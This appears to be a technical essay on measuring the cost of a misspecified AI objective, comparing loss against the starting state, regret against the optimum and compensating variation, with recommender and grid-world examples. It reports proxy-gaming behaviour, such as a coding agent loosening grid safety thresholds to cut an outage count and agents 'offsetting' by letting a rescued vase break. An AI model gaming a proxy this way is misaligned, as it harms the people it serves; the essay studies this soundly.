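# Measuring loss from a misspecified objective: against the status quo, against the optimum, and by compensation

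## Three ways to say that a wrong objective is costly

An AI system that pursues a goal needs a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome and an algorithm that searches for outcomes with high numbers. Designers can seldom write a function that covers everything people care about, so they write down the part they can state or measure, and the system maximises that part. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make such systems pursue what people want, often call the result "costly", or sometimes "arbitrarily costly". This can mean that people end up worse off than they were before the system acted, that they end up worse off than they could have been, or that no reasonable amount of something else would make up for what they lost. The same outcome can be costly in one sense and beneficial in another.

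### The model behind the terms

True utility, written U, is a function that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the people the system should serve. The proxy objective is the function the system actually maximises, and it omits or misstates part of true utility. Proxies are also common outside computing. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical analysis of when they do harm, mentions test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. People use proxies because the real goal is hard to measure. In AI, the standard example is the ranking of posts and videos. A platform may want its users to spend their time well, but its algorithm maximises clicks because it can measure them. Language models that learn from people's rankings of their answers are another example, since the rankings supply only what Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility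 of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a partial encoding of human values.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model in which the phrase "arbitrarily costly" has a precise meaning. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, with higher numbers better. The proxy objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the rest are called the unmentioned attributes. Because resources are limited, only some states are possible, and these form the feasible set. A state s is feasible if no attribute is below its own floor and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that rises with every attribute. The starting state is the state of the world when the system begins to act, and the optimum is the feasible state with the highest true utility. The system moves from the starting state through feasible states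 towards the highest value of the proxy that the feasible set allows.

At first there may be enough slack for the system to raise the mentioned attributes and leave the rest unchanged. Once the limits bind, raising one attribute requires lowering another, and lowering an unmentioned attribute does not reduce the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. They add that this "may not even be suboptimal". Whether the state is bad depends on U and on what one compares it with.

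Leaving attributes out is only one way to get an objective wrong. Cross and colleagues also study proxies that depend on every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates, and Neth discusses proxies based on something that nobody values in itself but that tends to correlate with what people do value. The measures below work in all of these cases because they depend only on true utility and the system's final state.

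### The three measures

Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the state in which the system ends up, and s* for the optimum. The loss against the start is

U(s₀) − U(s₁).

Loss against the status quo, which Neth calls actual proxy loss, is positive if people were better off before and negative if they have gained. Anyone deciding whether to switch a system on needs this number.

The shortfall from the optimum is

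U(s*) − U(s₁).

Machine-learning researchers call the shortfall from the optimum regret, and Neth calls it ideal proxy loss. It can never be negative, since no feasible state has higher utility than the optimum. It bears on whether to find out what people really want and maximise that, instead of maximising the proxy. Suppose that doing so would itself use up c units of utility. Neth points out that it is then at least as good as maximising the proxy exactly when c is no larger than the shortfall.

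The shortfall minus the loss against the start equals U(s*) − U(s₀), the improvement that was available at the start. This difference is never negative because the starting state is feasible, so the shortfall is always at least as large as the loss against the start. Evidence that a system made things worse is therefore also evidence of a shortfall, but a system can have a large shortfall and still produce a large gain.

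The third measure comes from economics, where John Hicks introduced it in 1939. Choose a good in which to count, such as money; economists call it the numeraire. The compensating variation is the amount m of that good which, given to people after the change, restores the utility they had before it:

U(s₁ plus m units of the good) = U(s₀).

If m is very large, the loss is hard to make up for in that good. If no m solves the equation, no amount of that good can make up for the loss, which is the strict meaning of a loss beyond compensation. If m is negative, people have gained, and taking that much of the good away would return them to where they began. The compensating variation still uses the starting state as its point of comparison, but it measures the loss in a good instead of in utility.

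### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

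If the squares of four numbers must add up to 100, the sum of the numbers is largest when they are all equal, so each is 5. The optimum is therefore (5, 5, 5, 5), in the order revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being, and its true utility is 20. An algorithm that maximises revenue plus engagement leaves diversity and well-being at zero and ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where true utility is 14.14.

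Whether 14.14 is a loss depends on where the platform began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it began with a chronological or random ranking, and so with high diversity and well-being, but they give no numbers for that state. For illustration, if the platform began at (1, 1, 7, 7), with true utility 16, the final state is a loss of 1.86 for its users and owners. If it began at (1, 1, 5, 5), with true utility 12, the same final state is a gain of 2.14. The shortfall from the optimum is 5.86 in both cases, because it does not depend on the starting state.

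More generally, if the proxy is the sum of J of the four attributes, each of those J attributes ends at 10/√J and true utility ends at 10√J.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final state | True utility | From the start worth 16 | From the start worth 12 | Shortfall from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | loss of 6 | loss of 2 | 10 |
| Revenue, engagement | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | loss of 1.86 | gain of 2.14 | 5.86 |
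| Revenue, engagement, diversity | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.32 | gain of 1.32 | gain of 5.32 | 2.68 |
| All four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | gain of 4 | gain of 8 | 0 |

Judged only against the first starting state, a proxy with two attributes does harm and one with three does good. The shortfall shrinks steadily from row to row and doesn't show where harm turns into benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that in their run of the example, every pair of attributes eventually generates negative utility. If each proxy is the sum of its two attributes, every pair ends at 14.14, so their result requires a starting state worth more than that.

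Neth constructs a smaller case with the same reversal. True utility is the sum of two attributes, x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Maximising x gives a true utility of about 4.25. This is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

The final state also doesn't show how true utility changes along the way. Suppose that the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), always uses its whole budget, and keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being. True utility then rises from 16 to 18.81 at (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) and to 20 at the optimum, (5, 5, 5, 5). The algorithm continues because the proxy is only 10 there and can still increase. True utility falls to 19.48 at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1). The trade-off is worst in the last stretch, from there to the final state.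 Revenue and engagement together gain 0.14, while diversity and well-being together lose 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall for their example, and many researchers consider it typical of a proxy that has gone wrong.

Compensation is easy to calculate here because every attribute adds to true utility one for one. From the first starting point, 1.86 extra units of ad revenue would restore the users and owners to a utility of 16. Those units would have to come from outside, because they would raise the sum of the attributes' squares to about 130, and the platform's budget is 100. The figure of 1.86 also depends on true utility being a plain sum. If each further unit of revenue mattered less than the one before, compensation would take more than 1.86 units, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

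### What a measurer has to settle

Anyone estimating such a loss, or checking a published estimate, has four questions to answer, and it helps to take them in order.

Any measure of loss from a wrong objective needs a baseline. The obvious choices are the starting state and the optimum, but researchers also use baselines close to the starting state. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use contemporary value, which they think of as the value of the designer's starting point before anyone has deployed an AI. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today, and an agent that does nothing preserves it. An agent that maximises a proxy based on the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the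 count but risks a catastrophic blackout. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares a system with its base policy, meaning its behaviour before optimisation for the proxy, because a designer may do better to keep the base policy if optimisation makes the system perform worse.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that comparing a system with the best policy in hindsight reflects the loss from a wrong objective more directly than considering the system's own value alone. This is a sound way to account for that loss, but it is less useful to an operator who cannot reach the optimum and must decide whether to deploy the system at all.

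Some definitions refer to neither the status quo nor the optimum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a problem is "u-costly" if fully optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or below, and their main theorem gives conditions under which u can be as low as one likes. The surrounding text describes people who end up worse off than at the start, but readers have to connect this to the definition by comparing u with the starting utility, U(s₀).

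The first two measures are in units of utility, which nobody can observe directly and which have no familiar scale. The compensating variation is in units of money or some other good, so a reader can judge whether it is large. But its size depends on which good is used. For example, a platform's users might accept some amount of diversity as compensation for a drop in engagement quality, but no amount of ad revenue.

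A loss measured in units of utility depends on the scale used, whereas the amount of a good that restores people to their old level stays the same however the levels are numbered. In the recommender example, the final state reaches 71 per cent of the optimum's utility, a loss of 29 per cent. Adding 100 to the utility of every state changes no one's preferences, but it brings the final state to 95 per cent of the optimum. The shortfall is 5.86 in both cases, but multiplying all the utilities by ten makes it 58.6. These figures therefore have meaning only once someone has fixed the zero and the unit by assigning numbers to two reference outcomes. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues set the worst imaginable outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

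The measured loss depends on the period, because the final state and the running total can differ even in sign. Suppose the recommender spends one month in each of the six states on its route from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Over those six months it produces 8.43 more true utility than the old ranking would have at 16 a month, although its last state is worse than its first. Each further month in the last state reduces that gain by 1.86, so by the end of the fifth the running total is below what the old ranking would have produced. The system therefore shows a gain after six months and a loss after a year. Both results assume that the old ranking would have kept producing 16 a month. Communities also change without a new algorithm, so over a long period the fair comparison is with the baseline value, the true utility that people would have obtained over the same months if the platform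 had never deployed the system.

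## Measuring the loss against the starting state

Measuring the loss against the starting state means choosing a comparison state and a period, then subtracting the value of the outcome from the value of the comparison state. Most disputes concern the comparison state, because the world may change for other reasons while the system runs. Even the theorem behind much of the discussion of proxies that cause arbitrarily large losses does not specify which comparison state to use.

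### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that true utility U and the constraint function C are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy is also continuous, and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. A rate function gives the rate at which each attribute changes at each moment, and the state at time t is the starting state plus all the changes up to t. The route must stay within the feasible set, and the proxy must eventually approach the highest value that the set allows, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. The model assumes nothing else about how the system behaves, so the theorem must hold for every route that meets these conditions.

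A problem is u-costly if every such route brings true utility down to u or below. Because a route may never stop, the definition describes long-run behavior in two cases. If the proxy converges to its highest value, true utility must eventually settle at u or below. If the proxy only repeatedly returns towards its highest value, true utility must repeatedly return to u or below.

Their Theorem 2 shows that two conditions are equivalent. The compactness condition concerns the world and people's preferences. For every u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, which here means it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The floor condition concerns the proxy. For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute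 k, there must be a level B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the floor of k lies below B.

The proof that compactness leads to costly outcomes is short. For any u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, so the proxy has a highest value on it, at some state s′. Lowering the unmentioned attribute k a little from s′ doesn't change the proxy, which ignores k, but it creates some slack, because C rises strictly with every attribute. Using that slack to raise a mentioned attribute increases the proxy. The new state is feasible if the floor of k leaves room for the step, and its proxy value is higher than that of any state worth at least u. A system that pushes the proxy to its limit must therefore end up in states worth less than u.

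For the other direction, suppose that compactness fails for some u. Then some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity through possible states that all have utility of at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that grows without limit along those states, so a system can maximise it while true utility keeps returning to u or higher. The simplest example has two attributes, with U = x + y and the constraint x + y ≤ 0. If the proxy is x and y cannot go below −b, the system ends at (b, −b). This state has utility 0 for every b, because the system gives up one unit of y for each unit of x and people are indifferent to that exchange.

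The theorem fixes u first and the floor second. In any one problem, though, the floors are already fixed. Since no attribute can fall below its floor and U rises with every attribute, true utility can't fall below its value with everything at the floor, and the loss against the start is at most U(s₀) minus that value. "Arbitrarily costly" therefore describes a family of problems with lower and lower floors, where a low enough floor can produce any given loss. Setting u = U(s₀) − M in the theorem guarantees a loss of at least M against the start. Applying the theorem to a real system then means estimating how low the omitted attribute can go and how much people care when it gets there.

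### Two attributes and an exponential loss

Let U = −exp(−x) − exp(−y), with the constraint x + y ≤ 0. The proxy is x, and the floor of y is −b. Utility is always negative. It falls steeply when either attribute becomes very low and hardly improves when an already high attribute rises further.

The compactness condition holds. If a state is worth at least u, neither exp(−x) nor exp(−y) can exceed −u, so x and y are both at least −ln(−u). Since their sum is at most 0, neither can be above ln(−u). The states worth at least u therefore lie in a bounded region. (If u is above −2 there are no such states, and the empty set counts as compact.)

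Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a test that is easier to apply. The sensitivity of an attribute is ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, roughly the utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness follows if three conditions hold. U and C must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Each sensitivity must never increase, and must tend to zero, as its attribute rises. Every ∂C/∂sᵢ must stay above some positive number. In the example, the sensitivities are exp(−x) and exp(−y) and both derivatives of C equal 1, so all three conditions hold.

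The system ends at (b, −b), where true utility is −exp(−b) − exp(b).

| Floor of y | Final state | True utility | From (0, 0), worth −2 | From (−1, −1), worth −5.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.09 | loss of 1.09 | gain of 2.35 |
| −5 | (5, −5) | −148.42 | loss of 146.42 | loss of 142.98 |
| −10 | (10, −10) | −22,026.47 | loss of 22,024.47 | loss of 22,021.03 |

True utility falls to −1,000 if the floor is about −6.91 or lower, and a low enough floor would bring it down to any other figure. At (10, −10), the system still puts all its resources into x, even though an extra unit would be worth about 22,026 if it went to y and 0.00005 if it went to x.

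The state (0, 0) is also the optimum, so the losses from there are the largest that any starting state could give. From (−1, −1), the system can first raise x to 1 without changing y, which raises true utility from −5.44 to −3.09. It then has to lower y, and true utility is back at −5.44 when y reaches about −1.66. People therefore end up better off than they began if the floor is above that level, and worse off if it is below. So even where the theorem applies, a poor start and a moderate floor can together produce a gain.

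The measured loss depends on when it is measured as well as on the floor. Suppose the floor on y is −10 and the system starts from (0, 0), trading one unit of y for one unit of x. When y has reached −5, the loss is less than one per cent of its final value. The last unit, from −9 to −10, accounts for 63 per cent of the final loss. The theorem concerns the final state and does not specify when the system reaches it, so a small measured loss after a year is compatible with a very large one later.

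### The recommender example can lose only a little

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example from the previous section behaves differently. They write in the plot caption that the utility generated becomes negative for every pair of attributes "because this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2". The compactness condition does hold, but the example breaks the model's assumption that the constraint function rises with each attribute. The constraint limits the sum of the attributes' squares, and a square rises with its attribute only when the attribute is positive. Once diversity is below zero, lowering it further uses up resources instead of freeing them.

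The feasible set is therefore a ball of radius 10 around zero. The lowest value of any feasible state is −20, at (−5, −5, −5, −5), so with u = −21 the problem is not u-costly, however low the floor is.

A system that has finished optimising can't get anywhere near −20. If all floors are at or below zero, every unmentioned attribute is exactly zero at the highest value of the proxy, since any other value would waste resources. No mentioned attribute is negative, since changing its sign would raise the proxy without using more resources. The final attributes are therefore non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 100, so their sum is at least 10. The best possible start has a true utility of 20, so the loss against any start is at most 10, whichever attributes the designer included in the proxy. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the limit is 5.86. A platform that starts with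 a true utility below 10 can only gain.

The text around the plot fits this reading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "negative utility generation" to mean that the system has left people below their starting level. A good enough starting state produces that result without the theorem.

A different constraint would make the loss unbounded. In Neth's two-attribute case, with the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the proxy x and a floor of 0 for y, the loss from the start at (3, 3) was 1.75. If the floor is −10, the outcome is worth −5.68 and the loss is 11.68. If the floor is −100, the loss is 101.68. Because 2^y keeps falling as y falls, lowering y always lets x rise a little more, although the gain soon becomes tiny. A real recommender resembles this case rather than the ball if a community's well-being can keep getting worse and each further decline still brings in some revenue.

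### Designs that guarantee a gain over the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for remedies that never leave people worse off than in the starting state. The simplest is to hold every attribute the proxy doesn't mention at its initial value. If the proxy is true utility with the unmentioned attributes set to those values, it equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so any improvement in the proxy also improves true utility.

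How much the remedy gains depends on the starting state. In the recommender example, if the system starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of budget, so there is no room to raise revenue or engagement, and true utility stays at 16. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the system can raise both to 5, which is the optimum and a gain of 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their results "say nothing about the amount of utility generated". They also expect it to be hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

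Their alternative is regular supervision. At fixed intervals a person checks the state of the world and either switches the system off, keeps the proxy or replaces it. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, from switching the system off at once, because the system might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the next check. So they also assume the system is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the mentioned ones. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, provided the move is small enough. The faster the system, the more often the person has to check to keep each move small.

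This explains why true utility rises and then falls in the recommender example, where an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a designer who includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy has initially picked the right attributes. All four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point the same proxy contains the wrong attributes.

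Combining the two remedies reaches the optimum. In each round, the proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds all the others constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), a round with revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and a round with engagement and well-being then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). However, to choose the proxy, the designer needs to know how sensitive well-being is, and the designer in the example originally left well-being out because it was so hard to measure.

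### Comparing with a world that does not stand still

In the model, only the system changes anything, so the starting state is the same as the world without the system, but outside the model the two differ. We can show this by varying what the old ranking would have produced over the six months from the previous section, in which the recommender produces 16, 18.81, 20, 19.48, 16 and 14.14 units of true utility.

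| Monthly utility under the old ranking | Sixth month | All six months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 throughout (the frozen starting state) | loss of 1.86 | gain of 8.43 |
| 16, falling by 1 each month | gain of 3.14 | gain of 23.43 |
| 16, rising by 0.5 each month | loss of 4.36 | gain of 0.93 |

If the community would have declined without the system, comparing it with the frozen starting state shows a loss in the sixth month even though the system has left people better off. The same comparison understates that month's loss by more than half if the community was improving. A platform can estimate how the community would have fared without the system by keeping a random group of users on the old ranking, though users in different groups influence one another.

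Researchers who try to build AI systems with little effect on the world have studied the same choice. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this work, calls it the baseline problem and explains that calling an effect small requires a "default world" to compare with, and that the intuitive candidates all have shortcomings. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give this world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They then compare the future given that the signal arrives with the future given that it does not.

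Two difficulties with this comparison also affect the measurement of loss. First, if the signal to turn on the AI failed, people would probably try again, so the comparison world would soon contain the AI too. Second, the AI's actions can have large effects by chance. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes differently because of them and so decides a very close election. Comparing the two histories would attribute the whole difference between the candidates to the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to compare what one could have predicted beforehand, and loss should likewise be measured as a difference in expected utilities.

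In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested three baselines on simple agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds. Each agent receives its reward minus a penalty for the distance between the current state and a baseline state. They scored each agent on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

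In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Under two of the three ways of measuring distance, a penalty based on the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt, and it scored 0. If the person had eaten the sushi, that would have been an irreversible change from the starting state, and the penalty would have counted it against the agent. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. With the other baselines, agents scored close to 1 under all the penalties.

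The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, fails in a different setting. The belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under most of the penalties with this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the same world.

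Part of this failure comes from penalising any difference from the baseline, whether good or bad. Subtracting true utilities avoids this, since a rescued vase then counts as a gain. But an agent that rescues a vase and later smashes it still shows no loss against inaction, because the vase would have broken anyway.

The stepwise inaction baseline detects the smashing because, at each step, it compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. All the penalties that used it avoided offsetting in the vase world. For the recommender, assuming that an idle month changes nothing, it gives gains of 2.81 and 1.19 followed by losses of 0.52, 3.48 and 1.86. These add up to the overall loss of 1.86 and show when the damage happened. In a world that changes by itself, the steps may not add up to the loss against never deploying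 the system, because each step begins from a state that the system has already altered.

Stepwise inaction can also mismeasure loss. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the comparison must simulate both acting and doing nothing into the future to detect the damage. Krakovna and colleagues could do this because they had a perfect simulator of their grid worlds. They also describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. The distortion is larger when the loss is measured in true utility, because every second of ordinary driving would count as preventing a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline without reference to the task.

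### Harm against a default

So far the loss has been a single net figure, which can hide the fact that some people end up worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both lead to 80 per cent survival, 30 points more than no treatment. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment.

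Their definition compares each outcome with what would have happened under a default action. Harm is the expected drop in utility, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better, and benefit is the expected rise, counting only the cases in which it would have been worse. They prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. With survival worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a net benefit of 0.3. Someone averse to harm can multiply the harm by 1 + λ, for some positive λ, and will then prefer treatment 1. A trial can't measure the harm directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so one needs a causal model, or at least bounds on the harm.

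The measured harm depends on the choice of default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and withholding treatment looks better than treatment 2. They compare all the available options at once and take recovery as the default, since effective treatments exist. Treatment 1 then harms the 16 per cent of patients who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2, and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent.

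In their approach the default is a level of utility, d, instead of an action. An action causes harm if the outcome's utility is below d and choosing that action rather than some alternative caused the worse outcome. The amount of harm is the smaller of d and the alternative's utility, minus the utility of the actual outcome. Changing d can reverse a choice even when the probabilities and utilities stay the same. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, worth 1, but kills with a small probability p. If d is 1, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If the patient has got used to life on medication and d is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is better.

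A default of this kind also deals with a bad starting state. If a platform's community was in a terrible condition when the recommender arrived, almost any outcome is a gain against the start. An evaluator may reply that users were entitled to something better and set d at that level. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts a missing tip as harm to a waiter only where waiters can expect tips, as in the United States, even though a waiter is worse off without one. It gives no general method for choosing d and accepts that reasonable people will disagree about it. The evaluator therefore has to argue for the entitlement, whereas anyone can look up the state on the first day.

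In an example from Beckers and colleagues, whether a self-driving car causes a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead, with too little time to give Bob, the driver, the standard ten-second warning before handing him control. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a mild injury. If full health is 1, the mild injury is 0.5 and the collision that would have followed from inaction is 0, the car has produced a gain of 0.5 compared with inaction, but a loss of 0.5 compared with Bob's condition a minute earlier. Bob adds that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him, an alternative the manufacturer had excluded. Beckers and colleagues don't settle the dispute, but their model shows that it is about which alternatives to include.

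They also defend the idea that something can cause harm without making a difference to the result. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. He loses nothing compared with the world without the heart attack, yet it harmed him. Whether a measure of loss should count such harm depends on its purpose. An operator deciding whether to switch on a system can ignore damage that would have happened anyway, but a court deciding who caused the damage can't.

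### When relabelling the default reverses the verdict

Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, uses two drugs to show a drawback of giving extra weight to harm. Compound A saves 10 per cent of patients and compound B saves 20 per cent. His Hippocratic utility, named after the oath to do no harm, compares a new drug with the default drug. It counts +1 for each patient whom only the new drug would save and −λ for each patient whom only the default drug would save, with λ greater than 1.

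Suppose A is the default because chemists discovered it first. If survival under one drug is independent of survival under the other, 18 per cent of patients would survive only with B and 8 per cent only with A. Switching to B scores 0.18 − 0.08λ, which is negative for any λ above 2.25. At λ = 3 the doctor stays with A, although B saves twice as many people. Now suppose chemists had discovered B first. Switching to A scores 0.08 − 0.18λ, so the doctor stays with B. The doctor's choice therefore depends on which drug was discovered first, which has no bearing on any patient.

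Simply subtracting utilities doesn't have this problem. With λ = 1, B is better than A by 0.10 whichever drug came first, and the choice of default only determines whether that difference counts as a gain from switching to B or a loss from switching to A. The reversal comes from weighting losses more heavily than gains, so anyone who reports a weighted harm needs a reason for the default that would still hold if the order of events changed.

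Strzalecki grants that there may be a case for the extra weight when the default is no intervention, but asks what counts as no intervention. Suppose that compound A is sold without a prescription, and that patients whose doctor does nothing will probably take it. "Do not treat" then means, in practice, treatment with A, so the argument for preferring it to B no longer holds. The same question arises for a recommender. If the platform switched it off, some users would move to a competitor with a similar algorithm, so the world without the system would still contain one with much the same proxy.

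## Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable outcome

The shortfall from the optimum, U(s*) − U(s₁), can be measured without choosing a default outcome. The best feasible outcome, s*, doesn't depend on which drug chemists discovered first or on what a platform's users would have done without the recommender. But whoever measures the shortfall has to decide whose utility ranks the outcomes and which outcomes count as feasible, and different decisions give very different numbers for the same system.

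### Choices inside the optimum

Machine-learning researchers usually compute this shortfall, or regret, for policies, which are rules that fix what a system does in each situation. A policy's regret is the expected true utility of the best policy minus that of the policy being measured.

The recommender that maximises revenue plus engagement ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), 5.86 below the optimum. If the owners care only about revenue, their best outcome is (10, 0, 0, 0), and the recommender leaves them 2.93 short of it. If the users care only about the other three attributes, their best outcome is (0, 5.77, 5.77, 5.77), worth 17.32 to them, and they are 10.25 short. Even at the overall optimum, (5, 5, 5, 5), the owners are 5 short and the users 2.32 short, because no state is best for both groups. So each group's regret includes whatever it gives up for the other.

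The optimum also depends on what information the best policy is allowed to use. Suppose half of the users spend their time well on long videos and half on short ones, and the platform can't tell them apart. If it shows everyone long videos, it serves half of them, and no rule the platform could use would serve more. Its regret is zero against the best policy with the same information but large against the best policy in hindsight, and that difference comes from the missing information rather than from a wrong objective.

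Marklund and colleagues represent the status quo by contemporary value, which they define as the highest expected value a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. Their typical example of such a policy is an untrained neural network. This baseline is therefore also an optimum, but only among uninformed policies.

Resources and technology decide which outcomes are feasible at all, and a powerful system can change both, as the growing-budget calculation below shows.

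### Why a small error everywhere costs little

Suppose a system receives a reward at every step, and the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e for every state and action. Let V(π) be the average true reward under policy π, and let V̂(π) be the average proxy reward. The average of errors no larger than e is also no larger than e, so V(π) and V̂(π) differ by at most e for every policy.

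Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the proxy. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The proxy reward of π* is at most e below its true reward, and the proxy reward of π̂ is at most e above its true reward. The proxy reward of π* is also no higher than that of π̂, because π̂ has the highest proxy reward of all policies. The regret is therefore at most 2e.

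If a proxy's ratings are off by at most e, no limit on the shortfall smaller than 2e holds in general. For example, if two options are truly worth 2e and 0 and the proxy rates both at e, the system may pick the worse one, which falls short of the best by exactly 2e.

Many researchers use a discounted sum instead of an average, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t, with g a little below 1. The errors then add up to at most e(1 + g + g² + …) = e/(1 − g) for each policy, and the regret is at most 2e/(1 − g). At g = 0.99 this is 200e. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted sum can reach 100, while the average can reach only 1, so the bound is the same fraction of the maximum in both cases.

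Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same three brackets to bound the loss from training on an approximate model of the world. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) applies the one-policy version. Its method finds good policies for a finite grid of reward functions. For any other reward function, it returns the policy of a nearby grid point, since a small change in the reward changes any policy's value only slightly.

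Lobel and Parr also allow for errors in the system's model of how the world responds, which can cause far larger losses than reward errors. With g = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.01 alone shifts a policy's value by at most 1 out of a possible 100. If the model's next-state probabilities are also off by a total of 0.02 in every state, their formula raises this limit to about 50. Doubling the limit to cover both π* and π̂ gives more than 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Anyone who attributes a measured shortfall to the objective therefore first has to rule out a poor model of the world.

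### Overrated options do more damage than underrated ones

The bound of 2e treats every error alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more informative one. Let f be the true objective, f̂ the proxy, x* the best option and x̂ the option that maximises the proxy. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

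(With infinitely many options, the minimum and maximum are limits that the values may only approach.) The minimum is small if the proxy scores at least one good option fairly, but the maximum is small only if the proxy doesn't greatly overrate any option. Suppose one of a thousand options is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. If the proxy scores the good option correctly, scoring all the worthless ones far too low causes no loss. But scoring a single worthless option at 1.1 loses the full value of 1, even if every other score is exactly right.

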